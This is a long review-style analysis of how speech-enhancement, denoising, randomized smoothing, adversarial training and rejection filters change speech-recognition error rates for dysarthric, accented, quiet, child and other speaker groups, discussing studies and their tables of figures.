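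De Groot, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech*, tested whether enhancement would make dysarthric speech easier to recognize. They hoped that a diffusion model would move it closer to typical speech. They used two diffusion enhancers, SGMSE and StoRM, and Noisereduce, a simple noise filter originally made for animal calls. Whisper-Turbo then transcribed recordings from two collections. TORGO has eight dysarthric and seven typical speakers saying words and sentences, and UASpeech has 15 dysarthric and 13 typical speakers saying single words. The table gives character error rates in percent.

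| Processing | TORGO sentences, typical | TORGO sentences, dysarthric | TORGO words, typical | TORGO words, dysarthric | UASpeech words, typical | UASpeech words, dysarthric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 22.7 | 18.2 | 85.6 | 9.3 | 165.2 |
| Noisereduce | 1.4 | 38.2 | 16.8 | 77.2 | 9.9 | 104.5 |
| StoRM | 1.6 | 40.1 | 24.5 | 89.7 | 10.5 | 115.2 |
| SGMSE | 1.6 | 40.9 | 17.9 | 83.1 | 11.2 | 133.6 |

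On sentences, SGMSE raised the error rate by 0.3 points for typical speakers and 18.2 points for dysarthric speakers. The relative increase was also larger for dysarthric speakers, at four fifths compared with about a quarter for typical speakers. Testing only typical speakers would have revealed almost no problem.

On single words the pattern reverses, at least in UASpeech, where SGMSE lowered the error rate for dysarthric speakers from 165.2% to 133.6% and raised it for typical speakers from 9.3% to 11.2%. De Groot and colleagues attribute the difference to context. With a single word, the recognizer has only the sound to rely on, and removing noise makes weak consonants easier to detect. In a sentence, Whisper's language model already uses the surrounding words, so enhancement helps less.

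This explains why enhancement might not help with sentences, but not why it nearly doubled the errors. The processing must also destroy information the recognizer needs, and the researchers suggest that it distorts important speech cues, especially in severe dysarthria. Part of the reversal may also come from the different starting error rates. Whisper started at 22.7% on dysarthric speakers' sentences, so it had far more correct words to lose there than on TORGO's single words, where it started at 85.6%. Enhancement changed the rate on those single words only a little, with SGMSE lowering it slightly and StoRM raising it.

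The improvement on UASpeech is also less useful than it looks. Substitutions and deletions together can't exceed 100% of the characters spoken, so at least 65 points of the original 165% error rate were insertions, text that Whisper added. Whisper could have reached 133.6% just by adding less text, without recognizing any more words. UASpeech recordings contain steady background noise, and removing it may have stopped some of these additions. A purifier that targets tiny alterations might not have that benefit, and a speaker with an error rate of 134% still can't use the recognizer.

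The main hypothesis, that cleaning pulls an unusual voice toward a typical one, can't be the whole explanation. Noisereduce has no learned model of normal speech, yet it added 15.5 points to dysarthric speakers' sentences, most of the harm that SGMSE did. A filter that suppresses whatever resembles steady noise might also suppress weak or breathy speech. If so, replacing a diffusion purifier with a simpler filter wouldn't necessarily protect dysarthric speakers.

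Further training greatly reduces the harm. De Groot and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on speech from the same collections, once with the original recordings and once with each enhanced version. Before fine-tuning, SGMSE added 12.8 points to the error rate over all of TORGO's dysarthric speech. Afterwards it added only 0.6 points, for a rate of 19.9% compared with 19.3% on the original recordings. Much of the damage therefore comes from a mismatch between the processed audio and what the recognizer has learned.

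The most severe cases fared worse than the average. With StoRM, the error rate for TORGO's severe group rose from 30.0% to 38.4%, while the mild group's rose from 5.9% to 6.4%. With SGMSE, the severe group's rate rose by 2.4 points and the mild group's fell by 0.6. On UASpeech, StoRM lowered the rate for typical speakers from 25.9% to 22.3% but raised it for the least intelligible dysarthric speakers from 64.4% to 69.3%. Each severity group contains only a few people, so the figures could easily change with other speakers. Still, in both collections the diffusion enhancers did the most harm to the people who were hardest to understand.

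Listening tests wouldn't have caught the problem, because people rated the enhanced words as better in quality at every level of dysarthria. An automatic quality score rose too. Okocha and Grant found a similar mismatch with codecs, where the setting that one automatic quality measure ranked first on African-accented conversations gave Whisper a WER of 68%. A developer who checks a purifier by how good its output sounds could approve one that makes some speakers much harder to recognize.

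### People in noisy places

If cleaning the audio helps anyone, it should be people surrounded by noise. The study of mock consultations by Chondhekar and colleagues, a technical report from the Indian health-technology company EkaCare, allows a rough test because it put the same recordings through a denoiser with and without added noise. The denoiser, MetricGAN+, raised errors in all 40 tests, but by very different amounts. It added 2.1 percentage points on average to the original recordings, 4.3 to recordings with hospital background noise, and 16.2 to recordings with Gaussian noise, a steady hiss. (The measure is a version of WER that ignores differences such as "5mg" and "five mg".)

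The denoiser also did more harm as noise increased. With faint background noise, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 50 dB, it raised Whisper's error rate from 6.5% to 9.8%. At 10 dB, about the level in a busy clinic, it raised the rate from 8.8% to 25.8%. The other three recognizers' error rates rose by 5 to 6 percentage points at 10 dB.

The researchers mixed in the noise artificially, recorded only company employees speaking mainly English, and didn't compare groups of speakers. The result for hiss may not apply to AudioPure, which adds Gaussian noise and then removes it, because AudioPure's network was trained on that kind of noise and MetricGAN+ was not. The audiobook results suggest that AudioPure handles the noise it adds much better than MetricGAN+ handles hiss.

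### Gender and region

Denoising can also narrow a gap between groups of speakers. *DENOASR* (Rai, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it could make recognition more equal for women and men. The researchers ran a small version of Whisper and a recognizer from NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit on recordings of Indian university lectures, European Parliament speeches, TED talks and read sentences. They measured inequality as the difference between the median WERs of women and men, in percentage points.

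The best method combined DEMUCS, a neural network that separates voices from other sound, with a filter that removes frequencies below 300 Hz. It narrowed the gap from 2.28 to 1.71 points for Whisper and from 2.68 to 2.28 for NeMo. MetricGAN+ widened NeMo's gap from 2.68 to 3.88 points and left Whisper's almost unchanged at 2.30. It raised the average WER of both recognizers by at least 2 points, which fits EkaCare's experience with the same denoiser. Across six methods and two recognizers, the gap narrowed in seven cases and widened in five. Whether denoising favors women or men evidently depends on the denoiser and the recognizer.

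Rai and colleagues noticed that denoising helped unintelligible recordings and harmed clear ones, so they tried selective denoising, which cleans a recording only if an automatic estimate of its intelligibility falls below a threshold. For each dataset, they used a small sample to find the threshold that most reduced the gender gap while preserving accuracy. A purifier could similarly process only suspicious audio.

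The gap narrowed in all eight combinations of dataset and recognizer, but the overall WER rose in seven of them. On the parliamentary speeches, NeMo's gap fell from a negligible 0.08 points to zero, while its WER rose from 2.71% to 3.33%. The paper doesn't give separate error rates for women and men, so the gap may have narrowed partly because one group's transcripts got worse.

The benefit nearly disappears for accents. On the lectures by speakers from different parts of India, selective denoising narrowed the gap between regions from 2.14 to 2.09 points for Whisper but widened it from 1.17 to 1.20 for NeMo.

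## Does adding noise hurt some speakers more?

Adding noise seems to hurt most the speakers whom a recognizer already transcribes poorly. The best evidence is a test of a real defense on two sets of audiobook readers, where the defense added more than three times as many errors for the harder set as for the easier one. The evidence for accents comes from tests of background noise, and there is almost no evidence for dysarthric or child speech. People in noisy places may lose less accuracy than people in quiet ones, because their recordings are already noisy.

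### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing runs a model on several copies of a recording, each with different random noise, and combines the answers. The method is simplest for a classifier $f$, which gives a recording $x$ one label $k$ from a fixed list. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, define the smoothed classifier $g$ as

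$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \Pr\left[f(x+\varepsilon) = k\right], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ is a separate random number for each sample of the recording, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier outputs the label that $f$ gives most often across noisy copies of the recording. An attacker's alteration is small compared with the noise, so noisy copies of an attacked recording closely resemble noisy copies of the original, and the smoothed classifier usually gives both recordings the same label.

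For classifiers, this comes with a guarantee. Let $p$ be the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label. If $p$ is above one half, no alteration smaller than

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the samples.

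The guarantee is weaker for speakers whose words the model labels less consistently across copies. If 99% of copies get the same label, $R$ is $2.33\sigma$. If 60% do, it is $0.25\sigma$, about a ninth as much. A speaker with an unfamiliar accent could therefore get less protection as well as more errors. If no label gets a majority, there is no guarantee, and some systems then reject the recording.

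Even the stronger guarantees are too small to cover realistic attacks. When Park and colleagues tested a keyword spotter with $\sigma = 0.02$, the median guarantee covered alterations 66 dB below the speech. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) found that attacks on Whisper typically work at 35 to 45 dB below the speech, which gives them over a hundred times as much power as those alterations. The case for smoothing in speech therefore depends on how well it performs against actual attacks.

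### Voting on transcripts

Voting on whole transcripts works poorly because so many different transcripts are possible. Suppose a recognizer gets each word of a 20-word sentence right in 90% of noisy copies, independently of the other words. Only about 12% of the copies will be entirely correct, and the rest will be wrong in many different ways. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) reports that 100 noisy copies typically produced 100 different transcripts, even when the noise was 15 dB below the speech.

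They solved this by voting on each word separately, using ROVER, a 1997 program that combines the outputs of several recognizers. It lines up the transcripts by word timing and picks the most common word at each position. Suppose the transcripts of three copies are "move the new crate", "move a blue crate" and "prove the blue crate". The vote gives "move the blue crate", which is correct even though none of the three transcripts was.

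With $\sigma = 0.02$, the older recognizer DeepSpeech2 had a WER of 63% on a single noisy copy. Choosing the most common of 100 transcripts raised the WER to 69%, while voting word by word on 16 copies lowered it to 50%. Using 32 copies was no better than using 16.

Voting removes only the errors that differ between copies. If a speaker's vowel makes "pen" sound like "pin" to the recognizer, most copies will be transcribed with "pin", and so the final transcript will be too. Voting therefore probably recovers fewer words for accented speakers, though the researchers didn't compare groups.

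Training the recognizer on noisy speech can also reduce the damage. It lowered DeepSpeech2's WER from 63% to 16% on a single copy, and to 12% with voting. For developers who can't retrain a model, Olivier and Raj suggest filtering out the noise after adding it, which gave a WER of 26% with voting. But in enhancement tests by de Groot and colleagues, a simple noise filter greatly increased errors on dysarthric speakers' sentences. Smoothing without retraining might therefore harm those speakers through both the noise and the filter.

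### The average cost

In early tests, smoothing greatly increased errors on ordinary speech. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, added noise once, without voting, to 100 audiobook recordings. The table compares their results with those of Olivier and Raj, who also used audiobooks. It shows WER in percent, without an attack.

| Study | Recognizer | $\sigma$ | No defense | With defense |
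|---|---|---|---|---|
| Żelasko and colleagues | DeepSpeech2 | 0.01 | 10.9 | 20.9 |
| Żelasko and colleagues | DeepSpeech2, trained on noise | 0.01 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Żelasko and colleagues | Espresso | 0.01 | 4.4 | 11.9 |
| Żelasko and colleagues | Espresso, trained on noise | 0.01 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Olivier and Raj, 2021 | DeepSpeech2, trained on noise, with voting | 0.02 | 9.7 | 12 |
| Olivier and Raj, 2022 | Whisper base | 0.02 | 3.4 | 9.6 |
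| Olivier and Raj, 2022 | Whisper base | 0.03 | 3.4 | 18.9 |

Training on noise explained most of the difference in how much smoothing hurt accuracy. For Espresso, this training cut the errors added by smoothing from 7.5 points to 1.2. Whisper base had no such training, and smoothing nearly tripled its WER at the lower noise level.

Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.02$ reduced Whisper base's WER under an attack 35 dB below the speech from 90.3% to 35.6%. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.03 doubled the errors on ordinary speech and gave no further protection, with WER under attack rising slightly to 37.6%.

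Added noise probably reduces accuracy less in larger models. When white noise (random noise spread evenly over all frequencies) was as strong as the speech, Whisper base had a WER of 77.9% and Whisper large 32.6%. But a more recent paper, *SPIRIT* (2025), still found a substantial loss of accuracy in a larger system. It added white noise to audiobook recordings before giving them to Qwen2-Audio, a large audio language model that uses Whisper's encoder. The weakest noise tested, about 0.02 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, raised the WER from 2.64% to 7.25%. The system added noise once and didn't use voting.

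Weaker noise would do less harm but might not protect against attacks. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested Gaussian noise as a defense for programs that remove noise from speech. The added noise gave reasonable protection only when it was strong enough to make the programs work worse, and the attacker in that test hadn't planned for the defense.

### Easy and hard speakers

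The *SPIRIT* test also included a second set of audiobook recordings, from speakers whose speech is harder to recognize. Both sets come from LibriSpeech, which has an easy test set called "clean" and a harder one called "other". *Quantizing Whisper-small* (2025) explains that LibriSpeech's creators ranked the speakers by an older recognizer's WER and split them into halves. They drew the easy set at random from the better half and the hard set from the third quarter of the ranking, so neither set includes the most difficult speakers. The table gives Qwen2-Audio's WER in percent.

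| Added white noise | Easier speakers | Harder speakers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64 | 5.25 | 2.6 |
| 5/255 | 7.25 | 21.30 | 14.1 |
| 15/255 | 15.56 | 40.64 | 25.1 |
| 25/255 | 27.88 | 58.10 | 30.2 |

In a test of a real defense on two groups of speakers doing the same task, the weakest noise added 4.6 points for the easier speakers and 16.1 for the harder ones. A denoiser in the same experiment added only 0.8 and 1.6 points, so noise was much more harmful than denoising for these speakers.

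The ratio between the two groups' error rates rises from 2.0 without noise to 2.9 with the weakest noise, then falls to 2.1 with the strongest. At the strongest noise level, the recognizer gets more than half of the harder speakers' words wrong.

The harder speakers aren't necessarily atypical, since the ranking was based on errors and not on accent, age or health. Some may have had poor microphones or recorded themselves too quietly. The result supports the narrower claim that noise does more harm where recognition is already difficult. The groups that had high error rates in the audits are likely to be affected in the same way, but nobody has shown by how much.

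### Quiet voices

Noise of a fixed strength affects quiet recordings more. A recording's RMS level is the square root of the average of its squared samples, and the signal-to-noise ratio after adding noise to a clean recording is

$$\text{SNR} = 20 \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{RMS level}}{\sigma}\right)$$

If $\sigma = 0.02$, for example, speech with an RMS level of 0.1 has an SNR of about 14 dB, while quieter speech at 0.03 has only about 3.5 dB. The second speaker has less than a tenth as much speech power relative to the noise, just from speaking more softly or sitting further from the microphone. Parkinson's disease often makes people's voices quieter, so a fixed $\sigma$ could particularly disadvantage them.

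Differences in level also make the keyword test by Park and colleagues look more reassuring than it is. Their model, trained on noise, stayed at about 92% accuracy for every $\sigma$ up to 0.02. But they appear, from their figures, to have first scaled each recording to an RMS level of 1, which would put the noise at least 34 dB below the speech. Olivier and Raj estimate that a $\sigma$ of 0.02 put the noise only 7 to 11 dB below the speech in most of their audiobook recordings. The weaker noise helped the keyword model, as did having only 12 labels to choose from.

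The remedy is to adjust the volume of each recording before adding noise, or to scale the noise to the recording. Adjusting the volume afterwards doesn't help, because it makes the speech and the noise louder together. *SpeechGuard* (2024) describes its defense as a simplified form of randomized smoothing with a single noisy copy. It sets the noise 24, 30, 48 or 60 dB below the speech in each recording, so a quiet speaker gets quieter noise.

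Adjusting the volume can also distort speech if the system amplifies a recording too much and cuts off the peaks that no longer fit. In the keyword test, cutting off peaks lowered accuracy from 92% to 80% at the weakest noise level, a much bigger loss than any noise level caused.

Scaling the noise to a recording's average power also slightly favors people who pause a lot, such as some people who stutter. If half of a recording is silence, its average power is half that of the speech in it, so noise set 20 dB below the average is 23 dB below the speech. But the noise also fills the pauses, where it might cause a recognizer to output words that nobody said.

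### People in noisy places

A fixed amount of added noise makes less difference to a recording that is already noisy. Suppose a system adds noise 20 dB below the speech. In a room with an SNR of 30 dB, the existing noise has a thousandth of the speech's power and the added noise has a hundredth. The total is 0.011 of the speech's power, an SNR of 19.6 dB. In a room with an SNR of 10 dB, the total is $0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11$, an SNR of 9.6 dB. The speaker in the quiet room loses 10.4 dB of SNR, while the speaker in the noisy room loses only 0.4 dB.

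Which speaker gains more errors depends on how steeply errors rise as the SNR falls. For the speaker in the noisy room to gain more, errors would have to rise about 25 times as fast per decibel near 10 dB as they do between 20 and 30 dB. That is possible if the recognizer makes almost no extra errors above 20 dB. But in the mock consultations by Chondhekar and colleagues, Whisper's error rate without a denoiser was only about 2 points higher at 10 dB than at 50 dB, so the curve was still fairly flat at 10 dB.

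*Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial Environments* (2024) mixed speech with the babble of eight other voices and found that Whisper's performance began to drop rapidly at a signal-to-noise ratio of around 5 dB. At −10 dB, its character error rate averaged about 300%, which means most of its output was made up.

Stronger added noise could push people in noisy places onto the steep part of the curve. If the system adds noise 10 dB below the speech, the SNR falls from 30 dB to just under 10 dB in the quiet room and from 10 dB to 7 dB in the noisy one. The person in the quiet room still loses far more decibels but ends up further from the steep part. This calculation treats all noise as equally harmful. Traffic is mostly low-pitched, and white noise covers the faint high-pitched consonants that traffic leaves audible, so the combination may be worse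 than the SNR implies.

Training with noise could help people in noisy places, as the rival hypothesis predicts. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) trained four types of speech recognizer with and without background noise, echoes and changes of speed. Adding these effects improved recognition of noisy speech and made the recognizers harder to attack. A developer could train a system this way without adding noise when people speak to it, but the training would then be the only protection.

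### Accents

The most detailed figures on accents come from tests by Ginjala and colleagues, who degraded the recordings from their audit in 12 ways and ran all nine models again. They added recorded background noise at 20, 10 and 0 dB, added echoes, inserted silence and blanked out parts of the audio. None of these was meant as a defense. To see whether a degradation widened the gaps between groups, they calculated a gap amplification ratio:

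$$\alpha = \frac{\text{max/min ratio with degraded audio}}{\text{max/min ratio with clean audio}}$$

A value above 1 means that the relative gap grew, and a value below 1 means that it shrank.

Noise at 10 dB widened the accent gap of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the model with the most equal error rates on clean audio. The table gives its WER in percent.

| Accent | Recordings | Clean | Noise at 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
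| African | 51 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| Australian | 98 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Canadian | 99 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| English (England) | 381 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Indian | 511 | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| American | 1,193 | 5.8 | 7.4 |

The max/min ratio rose from 1.82 to 2.96, so $\alpha$ was 1.63. But the second ratio compares African with Canadian accents, two of the smallest groups. Noise is unlikely to have made Canadian speech easier to recognize, and with only 99 recordings, the fall in errors from 4.6% to 3.9% could easily be chance.

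The two largest groups give a more reliable comparison. Noise added 3.5 points to the error rate for Indian accents and 1.6 for American ones, which raised the ratio between the two error rates from 1.34 to 1.53. The relative gap grew, but by much less than one would expect from an $\alpha$ of 1.63.

Harsher degradation mostly narrowed the relative gaps. When the researchers blanked out 30% of the audio, the ratio between ethnic groups fell for all nine models, with $\alpha$ between 0.36 and 0.79. Noise at 0 dB also reduced this ratio for most models, though a smaller ratio doesn't necessarily mean that any group is better off. But at 0 dB, Canary-Qwen-2.5B's accent gap grew by a factor of 1.39.

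These results could overstate the effect of smoothing because the researchers used the models as released, without the extra training that a developer would probably add and that removed most of the accuracy loss for Espresso. They could also understate it, because recorded noise seems to be much easier for recognizers than the Gaussian noise used in smoothing. Recorded noise at 0 dB raised Whisper-large-v3's average WER on Fair-Speech from 7.8% to 12.1%. In Olivier and Raj's tests, white noise at 0 dB raised an earlier Whisper large model's WER on audiobooks from 1.6% to 32.6%. The models and recordings differ, but probably not enough to explain a gap that large.

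Richards and colleagues trained models with Gaussian noise and compared them by speakers' accent, age and gender, but those models classify short recordings and don't transcribe speech.

### Gender and language

Gender gaps in degraded audio don't consistently favor either women or men. In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) tested speech recognizers under white noise, background noise, echoes and many other conditions. On average, the recognizers did worse on women in English and Spanish audiobooks, and worse on men in TED talks, meetings and Common Voice. A developer who tested on only one of these collections could easily conclude, wrongly, that recognizers generally do worse on one gender.

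The results are more consistent when comparing languages. Degraded audio raised the Whisper models' error rates more for Spanish than for English in almost every category. Whisper was trained on far more English than Spanish, so this fits the idea that noise hurts recognition more for speech that a model has had less training on. The Spanish recordings may also have been harder to transcribe for other reasons.

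### Silence and invented text

Inserted silence increased the accent gap the most. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted a silence lasting 25% of each recording's length, Whisper-small's max/min ratio for accents rose from 3.23 to 15.0, an $\alpha$ of 4.64. The WER for African accents more than quadrupled, while the WER for Canadian accents barely changed. The researchers think the silence made the decoder repeat text in loops.

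With longer silences, the effect nearly vanished ($\alpha$ was about 1.1). The African group had only 51 recordings, so a few long loops could have produced most of the increase.

Silence can also change which group has more errors. With silence lasting 75% of each recording's length, Whisper-large-v3's WER fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents and rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for accents from England. Most of the change came from invented words, which became rarer for the first group and far more common for the second. Developers therefore can't assume that any harm from a change will fall on the group that had the most errors before it.

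These tests inserted silence, which smoothing doesn't do, but they show that altering a recording can trigger invented text for some accents and not others. Word-by-word voting might remove some of that text if the loops differ between copies, but it would help less if every copy of a recording made the recognizer loop.

### Dysarthric and child speech

There seems to be no published test of randomized smoothing on dysarthric or child speech, or of a recognizer's errors when noise is added to such speech. The closest test for dysarthria is in *UNIT-DSR* (2024), which describes a system that turns dysarthric speech into clearer speech. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the input and had people listen to the output. Performance was fairly stable above 15 dB, but below 10 dB the system could no longer reconstruct important features of the speech sounds.

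Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.02$ would often push speech below that limit, because it left most audiobook recordings at 7 to 11 dB. But a recognizer might have a different limit, and the test included no typical speakers for comparison. The test suggests that moderate noise may be tolerable for some dysarthric speakers, but not that they would lose more words than other speakers.

For children, the nearest evidence comes from recorders they wear during the day. *Challenges in Automated Processing of Speech from Child Wearables* (2025) compared two programs that identify what type of speaker is talking, such as a child or an adult. Both did better when the recording had a higher SNR, and the one built on Whisper was no more robust to noise than the one trained on recordings of this kind. Whisper's large training set evidently didn't make up for its lack of such recordings. However, the noise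 was already in the children's surroundings, and neither program had to recognize words.

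## What did a group-by-group test of security defenses find?

Richards and colleagues found that security defenses protect and reject groups of speakers unequally. The largest gaps in false rejections were usually between accents. Adversarial training was associated with smaller accent and age gaps when the test speakers were in the training data, and with larger gaps when they might not have been. Of two rejection filters, randomized smoothing looked fairer, mainly because it can be set to reject almost nobody. No one seems to have published a replication, though later researchers have compared how attacks affect different groups when there is no defense.

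### Single words and small models

The researchers studied single words because existing rejection filters work on classifiers and adversarial training on full sentences would have needed far more computing. Their models were small convolutional networks, which slide learned filters along the waveform and choose one word from a fixed list.

One dataset, AudioMNIST, contains recordings of 60 people saying the digits zero to nine. Most are men in their twenties with German accents. Every speaker appears in both the training and the test recordings, similar to a device that has learned its owner's voice.

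The other dataset consists of short Common Voice clips with 13 possible words: the digits, "yes", "no" and "hey". It has about 15,000 training and 7,600 test recordings, in 14 accents. In this dataset, the model may be tested on speakers it wasn't trained on, and 14 combinations of gender, accent and age occur only in the test recordings.

The researchers trained 40 models on each dataset, one for each combination of two versions of the network, five strengths of adversarial training (including none) and four levels of random noise in training. One version omits batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values, because earlier work on images found that removing it made models harder to attack.

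### Measuring protection

An earlier paper, *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020), had estimated how large an alteration a model could withstand on each group's inputs. Richards and colleagues extended the idea to models with defenses. They attacked every model with full knowledge of its internals, at strengths $\epsilon$ from 0.0001 to 0.3, and added up each group's accuracy over that range:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{acc}}(s) = \int_{\epsilon_{\min}}^{\epsilon_{\max}} \text{accuracy of group } s \text{ at strength } \epsilon \; d\epsilon$$

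A perfect score is about 0.3, so dividing a score by 0.3 gives the average accuracy under attack. The researchers then took the largest difference between any two groups. They call this gap "defense parity", although a smaller value means more equal protection.

This measure mostly reflects very strong attacks, since two thirds of the range lies above 0.1. If $\epsilon$ limits the change to each sample, as is usual for this kind of attack, 0.1 is a hundred times the limit that Prescott and colleagues used against Whisper. So two groups could differ a lot under barely audible attacks without changing the gap much.

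### Adversarial training

During adversarial training, an attack changes each recording $x$ of a word $y$ in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's error, and keeps the total change $\delta$ within a set limit. Richards and colleagues used ten steps. The model then learned from the original and the attacked recording in equal measure, by minimizing

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,L(f(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

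where $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. A higher limit teaches the model to resist stronger attacks but usually makes it less accurate on ordinary speech. The table shows both effects on Common Voice. The second column of figures is the researchers' score divided by 0.3, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2 | 0.1 |
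| With noise (0.1) | 84.6 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial, limit 0.001 | 83.2 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial, limit 0.01 | 72.2 | 9.4 |
| Adversarial, limit 0.01, with noise (0.01) | 76.1 | 9.9 |
| Adversarial, limit 0.1, with noise (0.1), modified network | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The model in the last row guesses at random and gets about one word in 13 right. An attack can't make random guesses less accurate, so the model scores nearly as well under attack as the best working model. The researchers excluded such models from the rest of the analysis.

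They then looked for correlations between each kind of training and the size of the gaps. On AudioMNIST, adversarial training correlated with smaller gaps between accent groups and between age groups. On Common Voice, it correlated with larger gaps by accent, age and gender, most strongly by age. Removing batch normalization correlated with larger gaps on both datasets, while noise in training correlated only weakly with the gaps. The researchers conclude that adversarial training suits a system with a small set of known users and that noise is better for one open to everyone.

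A plausible reason for this difference is that adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer steady for audio close to its training recordings. A known speaker's next command is probably close to one of those recordings, while a command from a stranger with an unusual accent may not be close to any.

But failed models could have produced much of the AudioMNIST result. The researchers removed 15 of the 40 models because they were only guessing. At least six of the remaining 25 recognized fewer than 30% of digits with no attack, and two of those were within about 0.2 percentage points of the 10% expected from guessing. All six used adversarial training and batch normalization. A model that does badly for every group has small gaps between groups, so these six alone could make both techniques look fair.

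On Common Voice, without adversarial training, every model averaged below 2% accuracy under attack, which left little room for a gap between groups. The best adversarially trained models averaged almost 10%, which left more room. The larger gaps may therefore mean that some groups gained more protection than others, without any group losing it. Richards and colleagues speak of "unequal benefits", which fits this reading.

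The same applies to noise, whose link with the gaps may be weak only because it protected anyone so little in these tests. Training with noise did make full speech recognizers harder to attack in tests by Pizzi and colleagues, but they reported only averages over all speakers, so their results can't show whether it affected the gaps.

All these correlations come from 25 models on one dataset and 34 on the other, and only eight models in each set were trained without attacks. With 34 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.34 could easily be due to chance, even if the models were independent of each other.

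Adversarial training with a limit of 0.01 lowered average accuracy on ordinary speech from Common Voice by 15 percentage points. The published accuracies combine all speakers, so they don't show whether accuracy fell more for some accents than for others.

### Two ways to reject a recording

The first filter in the study, neural rejection, comes from robot vision. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, built it for the iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognize household objects. It gives an input a score $f_k(x)$ for each possible answer $k$, and the score falls as the input's internal features get further from the training examples of that answer. The filter accepts the best answer only if its score exceeds a threshold $t$:

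$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} \arg\max_k f_k(x) & \text{if } \max_k f_k(x) > t \\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Speech in a rare accent may be far from the training examples without being an attack. When Melis and colleagues made the filter stricter, it stopped more attacks but rejected more genuine images.

Neural rejection also fails against a strong enough attack, which moves an input in among the training examples of the wrong answer, where the filter accepts it. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, reports that the iCub filter is effective only against small alterations and causes some extra errors when there is no attack.

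The second filter uses randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the recording. Its rejection rule comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The system counts how many copies were classified as each of the two most common answers and calculates a p-value, the probability of a lead at least this large if the two answers were equally likely. It rejects the recording if the p-value is above a threshold $\alpha$.

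To compare the filters on clean recordings, Richards and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.001 to 1 and added up each group's false rejections:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{FPR}}(s) = \int_{\alpha_{\min}}^{\alpha_{\max}} \text{share of group } s \text{ rejected at threshold } \alpha \; d\alpha$$

The thresholds span almost exactly 1, so the result is roughly the group's average false rejection rate. As before, the researchers' "parity" is the difference between the worst-treated and best-treated groups. These are the results on Common Voice.

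| Filter | All speakers | Accent gap | Age gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural rejection | 0.337 | 0.273 | 0.101 | 0.014 |
| Smoothing, 10 copies | 0.116 | 0.178 | 0.119 | 0.069 |
| Smoothing, 10,000 copies | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Averaged over the thresholds, neural rejection rejected speech from one accent group about 27 percentage points more often than speech from another. Smoothing with ten copies had a smaller accent gap than neural rejection but larger age and gender gaps. With 1,000 copies, all three of smoothing's gaps were smaller than neural rejection's.

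The accent gap is probably somewhat inflated. The data has 14 accent groups but only three gender groups, and speakers with American accents make up 47% of it, so some accent groups must be small. With many small groups, the difference between the highest and lowest tends to be large by chance, even when the filter treats everyone alike.

Training the model on every AudioMNIST speaker did not ensure equal treatment. With neural rejection, the accent groups still differed noticeably, although the overall score was only 0.005.

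More training data from an accent didn't seem to help with neural rejection either. The correlation between an accent group's share of the Common Voice training data and its false rejections was −0.04, or almost none. For smoothing it averaged −0.65, so accents with more recordings tended to have fewer false rejections. A developer who uses smoothing might therefore reduce the harm by collecting more speech from the groups it rejects most. This looks less promising for neural rejection, though both correlations are based on at most 14 accents.

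### Is smoothing really fairer?

Richards and colleagues recommend rejection methods that use sampling, as smoothing does, because the gaps between groups shrink as the number of samples grows. But this happens almost automatically, because with enough samples the filter hardly ever rejects anything.

Suppose a speaker's word wins 60% of the votes and one other word gets the remaining 40%. With ten copies, the vote is 6 to 4 and the p-value is 0.75. With 100 copies, the p-value falls to 0.06. With 1,000 copies, it is below one in a billion, so the filter accepts the recording at every threshold in the study. The extra copies make it more certain which word is ahead, but the model still recognizes the speaker's word in only 60% of them.

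Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs. Their smoothed classifier gave no answer for 12% of images with 100 copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

A filter that uses very few copies can also treat every group equally. At the threshold of 0.001 that Cohen and colleagues used, a filter with ten copies would reject every recording, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.002. Every group would have a false rejection rate of 100%, so the gap between groups would be zero.

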